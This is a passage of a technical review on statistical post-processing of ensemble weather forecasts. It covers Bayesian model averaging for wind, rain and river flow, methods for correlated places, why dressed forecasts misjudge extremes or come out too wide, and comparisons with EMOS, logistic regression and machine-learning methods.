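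It is unclear whether the National Blend of Models still dresses its members. Dressing was part of the operational system's name in the National Weather Service's *Update to the National Blend of Model's (NBM) Quantile Mapping and Dressing* (2021). Version 5.0 replaced the previous version on 5 May 2026, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 30, 2026* (2026) lists the technical changes. Rain forecasts still go through quantile mapping, but fixed weights that favour high-resolution models have replaced equal weights, and the inputs now include two AI models. The file names still use the old abbreviation QMD, which now stands for quantile mapping, and the list of changes has no entry for dressing.

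*Planned Changes to the Winter Suite of the National Blend of Models* (Manikin, 2025) described version 5.0 as the last major upgrade before a new system. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) presented plans for that system to use machine learning for both bias correction and blending.

### Wind speed and wind vectors

Wind speed needs no separate chance of zero, at least in the Pacific Northwest. Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery (2010), in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging*, found that a gamma distribution fitted the speeds best without any transformation. Both the mean and the standard deviation of the kernel are linear in the forecast:

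$$\mu_k=b_0+b_1x_k,\qquad \sigma_k=c_0+c_1x_k .$$

With the estimates averaged over 2003, the kernel's mean is 2.94 knots plus 0.72 times the forecast, and its standard deviation is 1.41 knots plus 0.25 times the forecast. A forecast of 10 knots therefore gives a mean of 10.1 and a standard deviation of 3.9, and a forecast of 30 knots gives 24.5 and 8.9. The gamma kernel has a longer tail toward strong winds than a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. For the 10-knot forecast, it gives a nearly 2% chance that the wind exceeds 20 knots, about three times the Gaussian's.

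The observers had rounded the wind speeds to whole knots, so Sloughter and colleagues compared five ways of fitting the model, some of which allowed for the rounding. All five had a CRPS between 2.392 and 2.398 knots. The researchers recommended the version with the fewest parameters, which uses one regression for all eight members and has 11 parameters instead of 25.

A wind forecast often needs direction as well as speed, for example to predict where smoke will drift. In *Probabilistic Wind Vector Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging* (2013), Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery treated the wind as a pair of numbers, its west–east and south–north components. The regression for each member multiplies the forecast pair by a 2 × 2 matrix and adds a constant pair, so it can turn, shorten and shift the forecast wind. On 4 February 2003 it shortened the members' winds to between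 40% and 45% of their length and turned them 6 to 13 degrees anticlockwise.

The remaining errors had heavier tails than a two-dimensional Gaussian. Sloughter and colleagues therefore kept each error's direction but raised its length to the power 4/5, which turns an error of 20 knots into 11 and one of 10 knots into 6.3. They then fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the transformed errors, with one covariance matrix for all members. To issue a forecast, they drew many wind vectors from the fitted model and calculated speeds and directions from them.

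Both studies used two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in 2003, but the first predicted the highest wind over 18 hours and the second the wind at one moment. For eight members, the ideal coverage is 77.8%. The *energy score* in the table is the CRPS with distances between vectors instead of between numbers.

| | Climatology | Raw ensemble | BMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed: CRPS (knots) | 2.97 | 2.92 | 2.40 |
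| Maximum speed: coverage of 77.8% interval | 77.8% | 33.3% | 77.7% |
| Maximum speed: width of that interval (knots) | 13.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| Wind vector: energy score (knots) | 5.30 | 5.42 | 4.32 |
| Direction alone: angular CRPS | 30.2° | 36.8° | 28.8° |

Climatology here again pools all stations, but at Shelton, Washington, the speed forecasts also beat the station's own climatology, with a CRPS of 2.14 knots against 2.64. According to the paper, forecasts may not beat a station's own climatology where hills and valleys are too small for the model's grid to resolve.

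The vector model was less well calibrated for speed. Its 77.8% intervals for instantaneous speed covered only 69.4% of the observations. This may be because its kernel is the same size in calm and stormy weather, whereas the speed model's spread grows with the forecast.

When Sloughter and colleagues fitted the two wind components separately with ordinary Gaussian BMA, the energy score worsened by about 2%, from 4.32 to 4.43. The separate fits also lacked the power transformation, and presumably the matrix correction, so ignoring the correlation between the components may explain only part of the increase.

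### Several places or times

A forecast can be calibrated at every station and still give the wrong probabilities for events that involve several stations. For example, a boat might cross ten stretches of water, each with a 10% chance of a gale. Its chance of meeting at least one gale is 65% if the gales are independent, but 10% if they occur on all ten stretches or on none, even though the ten separate forecasts are the same in both cases.

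Ordinary BMA can't show which case applies, because it is fitted to each verification separately. A forecaster could pick one member at random, use it for every place and add kernel noise, but noise drawn independently at each place weakens the correlation between places. For example, if the members have variance 2 at each of two sites and are perfectly correlated between them, and the kernel variance is 4, the forecasts for the two sites have a correlation of only 2/(2+4), or 0.33.

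Roulston and Smith's stored error sets and Wang and Bishop's covariance matrix avoid the dilution because the noise they produce is correlated between places and times.

Another approach is to model the noise as a random field in which nearby places get similar values. For temperature, Berrocal, Raftery and Gneiting drew such a field and added it to a corrected member chosen by its BMA weight. Their 2008 paper, *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Field Forecasting Using a Two-Stage Spatial Model*, uses two fields for rain, one to determine where it falls and another to determine how heavy it is there. Because both fields vary smoothly across the map, the simulated rain falls in connected areas instead of at scattered points. The distribution at each place is still a chance of no rain plus a gamma distribution.

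Such a field needs a rule for how quickly the correlation falls with distance, and the rule is usually the same every day. The raw ensemble has day-specific information about the pattern, such as the position of a front. *Ensemble copula coupling* uses it by drawing as many values from each corrected distribution as there are members and arranging them in the order of the raw members. For example:

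| Member | Raw forecast at A and B | Corrected values after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 5 | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 11, 9 | 13, 12 |
| 3 | 9, 6 | 10, 8 |

The corrected values are 7, 10 and 13 at A and 4, 8 and 12 at B. Member 2 had the highest forecast at both places, so it gets the highest corrected value at both. The totals for the two places are 11, 18 and 25. Pairing the values in the opposite order would give 19, 18 and 17 and hide nearly all the uncertainty in the sum.

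Reordering takes very little computation and works with any kernel, because it leaves each place's distribution unchanged. But it copies any fault in the ensemble's pattern. If the raw members always move a front too uniformly across a region, so will the corrected ones. Zero rain in many members is also a problem, because their order is then arbitrary. A related method, the Schaake shuffle, takes the order from past observations instead, which avoids the model's faults but loses the ensemble's information about that day's weather.

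### Rivers

River flow, like rain, has many low values and a few very high ones. *Multi-model ensemble hydrologic prediction using Bayesian model averaging* (Duan, Ajami and colleagues, 2007) transforms the flow $y$ to $(y^\lambda-1)/\lambda$ before fitting, which makes the errors roughly Gaussian when $\lambda$ is chosen well. The ordinary BMA kernel then applies on the transformed scale.

Their ensemble had nine members, from three models of how a river basin turns rain into flow, each tuned separately for peak, middling and low flows. They tested it on three US basins, with separate periods for fitting and checking. The weighted mean generally had smaller daily errors than the best single member.

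They also fitted a separate set of weights for each range of flow, which generally did better than one set for all flows. That is plausible for these members, since a model tuned to peaks should get more weight in a flood than in a drought. However, each set is fitted to fewer cases, and the flood weights are fitted to the fewest.

### Conflicts, court votes and elections

In political science, the ensemble consists of different models that forecast the same event, rather than several runs of a weather model. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012), in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, combined such models to predict insurgencies in countries around the Pacific Rim, the votes of US Supreme Court justices, and the vote shares of US presidential candidates.

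A vote share can keep a Gaussian kernel. An insurgency or a justice's vote has only two outcomes, so each kernel is a single probability $p_k$. It comes from a logistic regression of past outcomes on the model's forecasts, after a transformation that pulls in forecasts close to 0 or 1. The predictive distribution is

$$\Pr(\text{yes})=\sum_k w_k\,p_k .$$

This kernel has no spread to estimate, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its probability. The likelihood also cannot become infinite during fitting, because no kernel can give an outcome a probability above 1.

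The EM steps are the same as for temperature, and a confident model loses more credit when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Suppose two equally weighted models put the chance that a justice will vote to overturn a ruling at 90% and 60%, for a combined forecast of 75%. If the justice votes to overturn it, the first model's credit rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If not, its credit falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2.

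In all three problems, the combination was more accurate on new cases than the individual models. This is encouraging but a fairly easy test, because averaging usually reduces errors even without fitted weights. In the economic forecasts that Graefe and colleagues reviewed, the simple average mostly did better than fitted weights.

### When past cases are few

Sixty years of presidential elections supply only 15 cases, compared with 5,900 in a month for the rain study, and elections have no equivalent of other weather stations whose data could be pooled. The wisdom-of-the-crowds parameter in Montgomery and colleagues' later work steadies the weights, but σ and the regression lines are also hard to estimate from so few cases. Suppose a forecaster regresses 15 election results on one model's forecasts and puts a Gaussian kernel with the fitted σ around the next forecast. Even if the errors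 are Gaussian, the 90% interval will contain the result only about 83% of the time, because the fitted σ is too small and the regression line is uncertain. A kernel with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution, would allow for this.

Having few past elections also makes the damage hard to detect. A forecaster whose 90% intervals cover only 75% of results would still miss two or fewer of 15 elections about a quarter of the time, and would then look well calibrated.

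The number of separate outbreaks is a better guide than the number of rows to how many weights the data can support. Thirty countries over ten years give 3,600 country-months, but a three-year insurgency fills 36 of them with nearly the same information.

Another problem is that an election model's coefficients usually come from the same few elections used to estimate its BMA weight, whereas a weather model's equations do not come from the 25 days in the training window. The election model's errors are therefore smaller on those elections than they would be on new ones, and the model with the most coefficients looks best. To correct for this, the forecaster has to refit each model for each past election using only earlier elections, then judge it on the resulting forecasts. The earliest elections are needed for the first fit, which leaves even fewer than 15 for estimating the weights.

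## Why can dressed forecasts misjudge extremes or come out too wide?

More past cases make the estimated weights and kernel spread more stable, but some errors remain however long the archive is. Dressing centres a kernel on each member's value, however rare that value is in the climate. It also adds the kernels together, and the combined distribution can be too wide even when each separate distribution is well calibrated.

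### A forecast of a very rare value

Suppose that temperature is measured as a departure from normal, scaled so that climatology is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a model's forecast equals the true value plus an independent random error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. If the model forecasts 3, plain dressing uses a Gaussian with variance 0.25 centered on 3, which gives a 50% chance that the temperature will exceed 3.

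That chance is much too high. A forecast of 3 could come from a true value of 2.5 and an error of +0.5, or from a true value of 3.5 and an error of −0.5. The two errors are equally likely, but a true value near 2.5 is about 20 times as common as one near 3.5. Most forecasts of 3 are therefore too high.

Bayes' rule allows for this. It multiplies the climatological density of each possible true value $y$ by the density of a forecast of 3 given that value:

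$$p(y\mid 3)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{y^2}{2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(3-y)^2}{2\times 0.25}\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-2.4)^2}{2\times 0.2}\Big).$$

The result is a Gaussian with mean 2.4 and variance 0.2. The value 3 lies 1.34 standard deviations above its mean, so the chance of exceeding it is 9%. The gap between the two methods grows with the forecast:

| Forecast | Centre by Bayes' rule | Chance of exceeding the forecast: dressing | Chance of exceeding the forecast: Bayes' rule |
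|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 50% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 50% | 9% |

A PIT histogram over all days would not reveal the problem, because the errors do have mean 0 and variance 0.25 and the histogram is therefore flat. The problem appears only when a forecaster sorts the cases by forecast value or compares long-run frequencies. Over all days, the dressed forecasts give values above 3 an average chance of 0.72%, but such values occur on only 0.13% of days.

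In idealised ensemble experiments, Bishop and Shanley (2008, *Bayesian model averaging's problematic treatment of extreme weather*) found that dressing and BMA are liable to give systematically unreliable probabilities for weather that is extreme for the climate. They traced the failure to the assumption that adding random noise to the forecasts samples the possible true values, even when the forecasts already have a realistic climate. For example, if the members vary from day to day with the climatological variance of 1, adding a kernel variance of 0.25 gives the dressed values a long-run variance of 1.25, so they reach extreme values too often.

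Bishop and Shanley argue that the dressed distribution describes how past forecasts scatter around a given true value better than it describes how the truth scatters around a given forecast. They therefore correct it by combining it with climatology through Bayes' rule, as in the example. In their experiments, the corrected forecasts were reliable for both extreme and ordinary weather.

### What a regression slope repairs

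The BMA of Raftery and colleagues already contains part of this repair. It regresses past verifications on each member's forecasts, and Hodyss, Satterfield and colleagues, in *Inaccuracies with Multimodel Postprocessing Methods Involving Weighted, Regression-Corrected Forecasts*, give the slope for forecasts like those in the example. With climatological variance $P$ and error variance $r$, it is

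$$b=\frac{P}{P+r}=\frac{1}{1.25}=0.8 .$$

The corrected forecast is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the errors left after the regression have variance 0.2, matching the mean and variance given by Bayes' rule. For a single member, a well-estimated slope therefore fully corrects the forecast's mean and variance.

The criticism applies mainly to dressing that corrects only the average error, because that correction leaves a forecast of 3 unchanged. Wilks and Hamill used this correction. With one year of training data, their dressed forecasts of unusually cold nights two days ahead were overconfident, since such nights happened less often than the high probabilities implied. Logistic regression had the same fault, so the short training record must explain some of it. With 15 years of data every method improved, but dressing improved least, as one would expect from a fault that more data cannot fix. Calibration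 was notably worse for the coldest 5% of nights than for the coldest third.

A straight regression line can still fail for extremes. Suppose a model is accurate on ordinary days but misses the strongest heat by several degrees because its soil never dries out enough. Almost all the training data come from ordinary days, so the line fits those days and will be wrong for the heatwave. In *A comparison of ensemble post-processing methods for extreme events*, Williams, Ferro and Kwasniok (2015) tested a more flexible bias correction, one that depends on the ensemble mean, on a toy atmosphere with a deliberately imperfect forecast model. It considerably improved forecasts of rare events.

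### Members that collapse together

Regressing each member separately has its own drawback, which is greatest at long lead times. *Comparison of ensemble-MOS methods in the Lorenz '96 setting* (Wilks, 2006) tested several post-processing methods on the kind of toy model of the atmosphere that Roulston and Smith had used. According to Hodyss and colleagues, it showed that the regressed members tend to converge on a single value related to climatology as the lead time grows. BMA then typically fits wide kernels to replace the lost scatter.

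Suppose a large ensemble needs no correction. The predictable part of the weather has variance 0.3, and both the members and the verification scatter around it with an average variance of 0.7. A single member then predicts the verification poorly, and regressing the verification on it gives a slope of only 0.3. Multiplying every member by 0.3 reduces the variance of their scatter from 0.7 to 0.3² × 0.7, or about 0.06. The kernels then have to supply nearly all of the forecast's spread, which takes a kernel variance of about 0.78.

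On average the width is then adequate, but it hardly changes from day to day:

| Ensemble variance on the day | Correct standard deviation | Standard deviation after regressing each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (half the average) | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 (average) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.40 (twice the average) | 1.18 | 0.95 |

The raw ensemble's spread matched the uncertainty, so it indicated which days were predictable, and the correction removed almost all of that information. The correction also made the forecast mean worse by giving it a slope of 0.3, which suits a single member, instead of 1, which suits the mean of many members.

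In *A comparison between raw EPS output, (modified) BMA and extended LR*, Schmeits and Kok found this problem in real rain forecasts. They verified the European Centre's reforecasts for the autumns of 1982 to 2001 against a dense network of Dutch volunteer observers, using daily rain averaged over 12 grid boxes. BMA beat the raw ensemble at 30 hours ahead, but from 54 hours on it was no better or was worse. They attributed this to the separate regressions, which had pulled the members together and left the corrected ensemble underdispersed.

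They then replaced the regressions with a simple bias correction and changed the formula for the chance of rain. BMA improved significantly at the longer lead times they checked, such as 78 hours, and stayed about the same at 30 hours. Because they made both changes at once, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Even the modified version was generally not significantly better than the raw ensemble, so for this ensemble the changes mostly recovered skill that the original version had lost.

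### Too much climatology

Hodyss and colleagues showed that separate regressions lean too heavily on climatology even when the weights are right. Suppose that a second model, with the same error variance of 0.25 but independent errors, also forecasts 3. Two independent forecasts of a rare value are stronger evidence than one. Bayes' rule now gives climatology a weight of

$$\frac{r}{2P+r}=\frac{0.25}{2.25}=0.11$$

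and puts the centre at 2.67. BMA multiplies each forecast by 0.8 and averages them, so its centre stays at 2.4. With 50 such forecasts, all independent and averaging 3, the true value would almost certainly be close to 3, but BMA would still forecast 2.4. The slope that stopped a single member from exaggerating extremes now makes the combined forecast understate them.

When members are equally good, BMA does worst if their errors are independent. If all members shared the same error, a second forecast would add nothing and BMA would give the right answer. Real weather forecasts fall between these cases. In simulations with two forecasts, Hodyss and colleagues found the largest losses when both forecasts were fairly inaccurate and independent, or when their errors were highly correlated but one forecast was much better than the other.

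Their alternative regresses in the opposite direction. It models how the best forecast depends on the truth, then how the next forecast depends on both the truth and the best forecast, and combines these with climatology through Bayes' rule. They tested it on ocean wave heights in the North Pacific in February 2012, using 60 days of training data and two wave forecasts, one driven by US Navy winds and the other by National Weather Service winds. The mean of the Bayesian forecast had a smaller squared error than BMA's at all latitudes except near 60°N. Waves there had varied much more in the training period than in February, which favours any method that stays close to the average. The test covered only one month and one ocean, but its results agree with the theory.

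When the members are exchangeable, a simpler remedy is to apply regression to the ensemble mean and treat the scatter separately. Hodyss and colleagues prove that, for equally good forecasts with independent errors, this gives the same centre as Bayes' rule. Affine kernel dressing follows the same principle. The remedy does not carry over directly to models of different quality. They need a regression on all the models together, which brings back the problem of estimating many coefficients from few cases.

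### Why an average of good forecasts is too wide

A dressed forecast can be too wide even if every kernel is a perfectly calibrated forecast by itself. Suppose two equally good forecasts are each a Gaussian with variance 4, and their errors do have variance 4. On a typical day their centres are 2°C apart, so each is 1°C from their mean and the between-member variance is 1. Averaging the two distributions with equal weights gives a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, which is larger than the error variance of either forecast.

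But the mean of the two centres is more accurate than either. For any verification $y$ and centres $m_1,\dots,m_K$ with mean $\bar m$ and variance $s^2$,

$$\frac1K\sum_k (y-m_k)^2=(y-\bar m)^2+s^2 .$$

The average squared error of the members is 4 and $s^2$ is 1, so the mean has a squared error of 3. The forecast variance should therefore be 3, but it is 5. To correct this, the kernel variance has to fall from 4 to 2, which reduces the kernel spread from 2°C to 1.4°C.

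In general, if the members have error variance $V$, the kernel variance that gives the right total is

$$\sigma^2=(V-s^2)-s^2=V-2s^2 ,$$

with $s^2$ averaged over the training data. No positive value works if $s^2$ is at least half of $V$. When the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the average $s^2$ is $(1-1/K)(1-\rho)V$, so the formula fails when

$$\rho\le\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)} .$$

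A kernel can give the forecast the right width only if the correlation between members' errors is at least 0 for two forecasts, 0.43 for eight and 0.49 for fifty. Below that limit, the members disagree so much that the dressed forecast is too wide with any kernel. The kernel would need a negative variance, which Wang and Bishop's formula can also produce.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that the widening is unavoidable, whatever the shape of the distributions. Their proof uses the PIT values. If forecast $k$ has the cumulative distribution $F_k$, the weighted average has the PIT value

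$$\sum_k w_kF_k(y)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k ,$$

which is the same weighted average of the separate PIT values. When each forecast is calibrated, its PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have variance 1/12, about 0.083. An average of several such values has a smaller variance, unless the forecasts are all the same. Its PIT values therefore crowd towards the middle, and the histogram has a hump. If two sets of PIT values have a correlation of 0.5, for instance, the variance of their average is 0.0625.

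The theorem also explains why plain averaging so often works, since many forecasts are too narrow and averaging widens them. Even an average that is too wide can be better than any single forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who each had some shared and some private information. The individual forecasts had standard deviations of 1.73 to 1.79 and the average had 1.94, but the average had a better ignorance score than the best single forecaster, 1.92 against 1.99. Rescaling the average's components improved its score to 1.89.

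### Narrower kernels and bent probabilities

BMA avoids most of the excess width because it estimates the kernel spread together with the weights. Calibrating each member first and then averaging the distributions leaves the full excess. Gneiting and Ranjan compared the two approaches on two-day forecasts of maximum temperature at Seattle–Tacoma airport, using the University of Washington's eight members, 500 training days and 559 test days. The kernel spreads were 1.96 to 2.21°C when fitted separately for each member, but only 1.57°C when fitted jointly by BMA.

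The *spread-adjusted average* makes the same correction afterwards. It keeps the centre of every distribution and multiplies every width by a common factor $c$, estimated from past data. In the example with two forecasts, $c$ would be 1.4/2, or about 0.7. For Seattle it was 0.77, and Berrocal and colleagues had found factors between 0.65 and 1.03 in earlier weather forecasts. Shrinking the kernels does not move their centres, however. If two members always miss in opposite directions, as in the earlier BMA example, a very small $c$ leaves two spikes with almost no probability between them, where the verification falls.

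The *beta-transformed average* changes the probabilities instead of the kernels:

$$G(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_k w_kF_k(y)\Big),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ nothing changes. With equal values above 1, as *Forecast combinations* explains, the transform raises probabilities above 0.5 and lowers those below it. For $\alpha=\beta=2$ the formula is $3u^2-2u^3$, which turns an averaged frost risk of 20% into 10% and one of 90% into 97%. For the two members that miss in opposite directions, large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ move the probability towards the middle, where it belongs.

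| Seattle–Tacoma, test period | Typical standard deviation | PIT variance (ideal 0.083) | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member by ignorance | 2.00°C | 0.069 | 2.041 |
| Plain average | 2.15°C | 0.057 | 2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted average | 1.79°C | 0.070 | 1.961 |
| Beta-transformed average | 1.77°C | 0.072 | 1.960 |
| BMA | 1.80°C | 0.070 | 1.963 |

The three corrected versions are practically equivalent here. All remain somewhat too wide, probably because the test period was easier to forecast than the training period. The separately fitted members were also too wide, which supports this explanation.

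Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem guarantees that some choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the PIT values the right variance, but this doesn't ensure calibration, because their histogram can have the right variance and still be uneven. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which applies the beta transform to the timing of weather events, goes further than the theorem allows when it concludes that the combined forecast will be calibrated. *Forecast combinations* describes a more flexible version that mixes several beta transforms, which produced well-calibrated forecasts and substantially outperformed the plain average.

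The transform also changes the tails strongly. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at the Seattle value of 1.47, it reduces a 1% probability from the plain average to about 0.2%. Ordinary days determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so anyone who needs the probability of a rare event should check such a reduction against similar rare events.

These corrections also need more data. The combination can only be trained on cases that already have post-processed forecasts, so the forecaster has to fit the separate forecasts on earlier data (Baran and Lerch, 2016, *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*). Gneiting and Ranjan accept that a plain average may be the best choice when past cases are scarce.

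### Averaging quantiles

Another option is to average the forecasts' *quantiles*, the values below which the outcome has a given probability of falling. The forecaster averages the two medians, then the two 90% quantiles, and so on for every probability. Two Gaussians with variance 4, centred at 9 and 11°C, give one Gaussian centred at 10°C with variance 4. That variance is smaller than the 5 from averaging the probabilities, but still larger than the correct 3.

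In *Model averaging methods to merge statistical and dynamic seasonal streamflow forecasts*, Schepen and Wang compared BMA with quantile averaging for merging a statistical forecast with one from a dynamic model at 12 Australian river sites. The BMA forecasts were sometimes unrealistically wide and even had two peaks, while quantile averaging always gave reasonably well-defined distributions. The two methods had similar skill and reliability, so the main advantage of quantile averaging was that its forecasts were easier to use.

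Quantile averaging works much better for merging two complete forecasts of this kind than for dressing an ensemble. If every member has the same Gaussian kernel, the quantile average is a single Gaussian with the kernel's variance, however far apart the members are, so the forecast is equally wide every day. When uncertainty about a cold front splits the members into two groups, the quantile average also peaks between them, at an unlikely temperature, whereas BMA correctly gives two peaks.

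### Estimated parameters and rare events

Even a forecast of the right form can understate the probability of rare events if the forecaster treats estimated parameters as exact. Suppose a single Gaussian kernel is correct, and the forecaster sets a threshold 3.09 estimated standard deviations above the centre, expecting values to exceed it 0.1% of the time. With 25 independent past cases, the estimated standard deviation is typically about 14% too high or too low. If it is 14% too low, values exceed the threshold 0.39% of the time. If it is 14% too high, they exceed it 0.02% of the time. The average of the two is 0.2%, twice the intended risk, because the underestimate adds much more risk than the overestimate removes.

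Errors in the bias correction add to this, as does the tendency of maximum likelihood to underestimate σ. For Gaussian errors the combined effect is:

| Stated chance of exceeding a high threshold | Actual frequency, 25 independent cases | Actual frequency, 580 independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.52% |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.11% |

A frequency of 11.5% instead of 10% would be hard to notice, but the frequency of the rarest events is off by a factor of more than three. Pooling stations only partly solves this, because their errors are correlated.

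Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, measured this effect for 12 distributions used in climate science. For each distribution, they simulated 5,000 sets of 50 values, representing 50 years of annual records, fitted the distribution to each set by maximum likelihood and calculated how often new values would exceed the estimated thresholds. For the generalised extreme value distribution, a standard choice for annual maxima, new values exceeded the estimated "200-year" level more than once in 100 years. If a government used such estimates to design 1,000 flood defences for a 1% yearly chance of failure, it should expect more than ten failures a year.

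Their remedy is to average the forecast over all plausible parameter values instead of using only the best-fitting ones. The average depends on a prior distribution for the parameters, which they choose so that the resulting probabilities match observed frequencies. For ten of the 12 distributions, a prior known from theory removes the bias. The generalised extreme value distribution has no such prior, but one of the methods they tried greatly reduced the bias. When they applied the revised method to summer maximum temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands, the 2018 heatwave had a shorter return period, so it was less exceptional than earlier estimates had implied.

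For a single Gaussian kernel, the remedy amounts to replacing the Gaussian with a slightly wider Student's t distribution. A dressed ensemble with fitted weights is not among the 12 distributions. A forecaster can still average over many plausible sets of weights and kernel spreads, as the fully Bayesian version of BMA does, but no theorem guarantees that the resulting tail probabilities are exact.

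Treating estimates as exact understates the risk of extremes most on ordinary days, when the extreme value lies far from every member. This does not cancel the error that Bishop and Shanley found, because dressing without a regression slope overstates the risk mainly on days when the forecast itself is extreme.

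## How does dressing compare with other ways of post-processing an ensemble?

Other post-processing methods can produce a calibrated probability forecast without kernels. The most common one reduces the ensemble to its mean and variance and issues a single Gaussian. Others estimate one probability at a time, adjust the members themselves, or use a machine-learning model to learn the forecast distribution from many past cases.

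### One Gaussian for the whole ensemble

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues called their 2005 method *ensemble model output statistics*, or EMOS. Many papers call it nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression. For exchangeable members the forecast is

$$Y\sim N\big(a+b\,\bar x,\;\;c+d\,s^2\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean and $s^2$ the ensemble variance. It has four parameters, usually chosen to minimise the CRPS on the training data. If the members come from different models, each can have its own coefficient in the mean, which makes $K+3$ parameters for $K$ members.

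With $a=0.5$, $b=0.95$, $c=1.2$, $d=0.6$ and an ensemble mean of 2°C, the forecast is centred on 2.4°C. An ensemble variance of 1 gives a forecast standard deviation of 1.3°C and a 4% chance of frost, while a variance of 9 gives 2.6°C and 18%.

EMOS assumes that the forecast distribution has a known shape and that its variance is a linear function of the ensemble variance, with slope $d$. Because $d$ can be below 1, EMOS can narrow an ensemble that is too wide, which plain dressing cannot do. If the ensemble's spread carries no information, the fit sets $d$ to zero, and EMOS becomes an ordinary regression with the same error variance every day. For wind speed, forecasters replace the Gaussian with a distribution that cannot go below zero.

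In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2021) write that BMA and EMOS tend to perform equally well, and that EMOS has become widely used because it is simpler.

### One threshold at a time

*Logistic regression* estimates the probability of a single event, such as a temperature at or below $q$. Wilks and Hamill used the form

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(Y\le q)}{1-\Pr(Y\le q)}=b_0+b_1\,\bar x+b_2\,\bar x\,s .$$

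The last term lets the ensemble's standard deviation $s$ change how quickly the probability responds to the ensemble mean. Suppose the frost threshold is 0°C, the ensemble mean is 3°C, and the coefficients are $b_0=0$, $b_1=-0.8$ and $b_2=0.1$. The chance of frost is then 11% when $s$ is 1°C and 23% when $s$ is 4°C.

Logistic regression does not assume a shape for the whole distribution, but it needs two or three coefficients for every threshold, or up to 21 for seven thresholds. The separate fits can also contradict each other, for example by giving a 30% chance of a temperature below 0°C and a 28% chance of one below 1°C. Extended logistic regression avoids this by adding the threshold to the equation as another predictor, so that one set of coefficients serves all thresholds.

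### Moving the members

*Member-by-member* post-processing keeps the ensemble and corrects it:

$$\tilde x_i=(a+b\,\bar x)+\gamma\,(x_i-\bar x),\qquad \gamma=c+\frac d\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the average distance between two members. The correction has four parameters. It shifts the ensemble mean and stretches or shrinks the scatter around it, so the average distance between members becomes $c\,\delta+d$. With $c=0.6$ and $d=1$, a distance of 1°C grows to 1.6°C and a distance of 5°C shrinks to 4°C.

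Shifting and stretching the members is affine dressing without the kernels. It adds no random noise, so the members keep their order at every place and hour, and the corrected ensemble keeps the raw one's pattern across the map. Dressing with independent noise weakens that pattern. But the corrected ensemble still has the same number of values, so ten members give probabilities in steps of 10%. Stretching also can't add spread when all the members are identical, whereas a kernel still gives the forecast some width.

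Each corrected member depends on all the others through the ensemble mean, which complicates the fit for small ensembles. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* examines the "fair" CRPS, which removes the advantage of having more members. For a linear correction like this one, minimizing the fair score tends to produce ensembles that are too wide, while minimizing the ordinary CRPS tends to produce forecasts that vary too little. Both effects vanish as the ensemble grows.

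### Learning the distribution from past cases

*Quantile regression* fits each quantile of the forecast separately, using an uneven penalty. For the 90% quantile, the penalty for a forecast one unit too low is nine times the penalty for one that is one unit too high, so the total penalty is lowest when 10% of the outcomes lie above the fitted quantile. Kocsis and Baran fitted 50 quantiles as smooth functions of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the ensemble, with a constraint that keeps the quantile curves from crossing.

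A *quantile regression forest* uses decision trees instead of equations:

1. Draw a random subset of the past cases.
2. Split it in two at the value of some predictor that best separates high outcomes from low ones, choosing among a random selection of predictors.
3. Keep splitting each part until the groups are small, which completes one tree.
4. Grow many such trees.
5. For a new forecast, find the group it falls into in each tree, and read the quantiles off the past verifications in those groups.

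The forest assumes no particular shape for the forecast distribution and has no fixed number of parameters. Its forecasts are made up of past observations, so it can never forecast a value higher than the highest in the training data.

Neural networks can take many predictors and learn nonlinear relationships between them. Schulz and Lerch built three kinds. The first returns the location and scale of a distribution whose type is chosen in advance, as EMOS does, but uses a network instead of linear equations. The second returns 13 coefficients that define a smooth quantile function. The third returns the probabilities of 20 intervals. A single network is used for all stations and learns a few numbers that describe each station. With 70 inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 nodes, a network of the first kind would have about 6,700 weights. Schulz and Lerch averaged ten networks to make the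 result more stable.

| Method | Main assumption | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dressing | errors around each member have one fixed distribution | 2 |
| BMA, exchangeable members | the same, after a regression | 3 |
| EMOS | one distribution of known shape | 4 |
| Member-by-member | the members need only shifting and stretching | 4 |
| Logistic regression | the log-odds are linear in the predictors | 2 or 3 per threshold |
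| Quantile regression forest | similar past cases had similar outcomes | no fixed number |
| Neural network | depends on the output chosen | thousands |

### When do separate kernels help?

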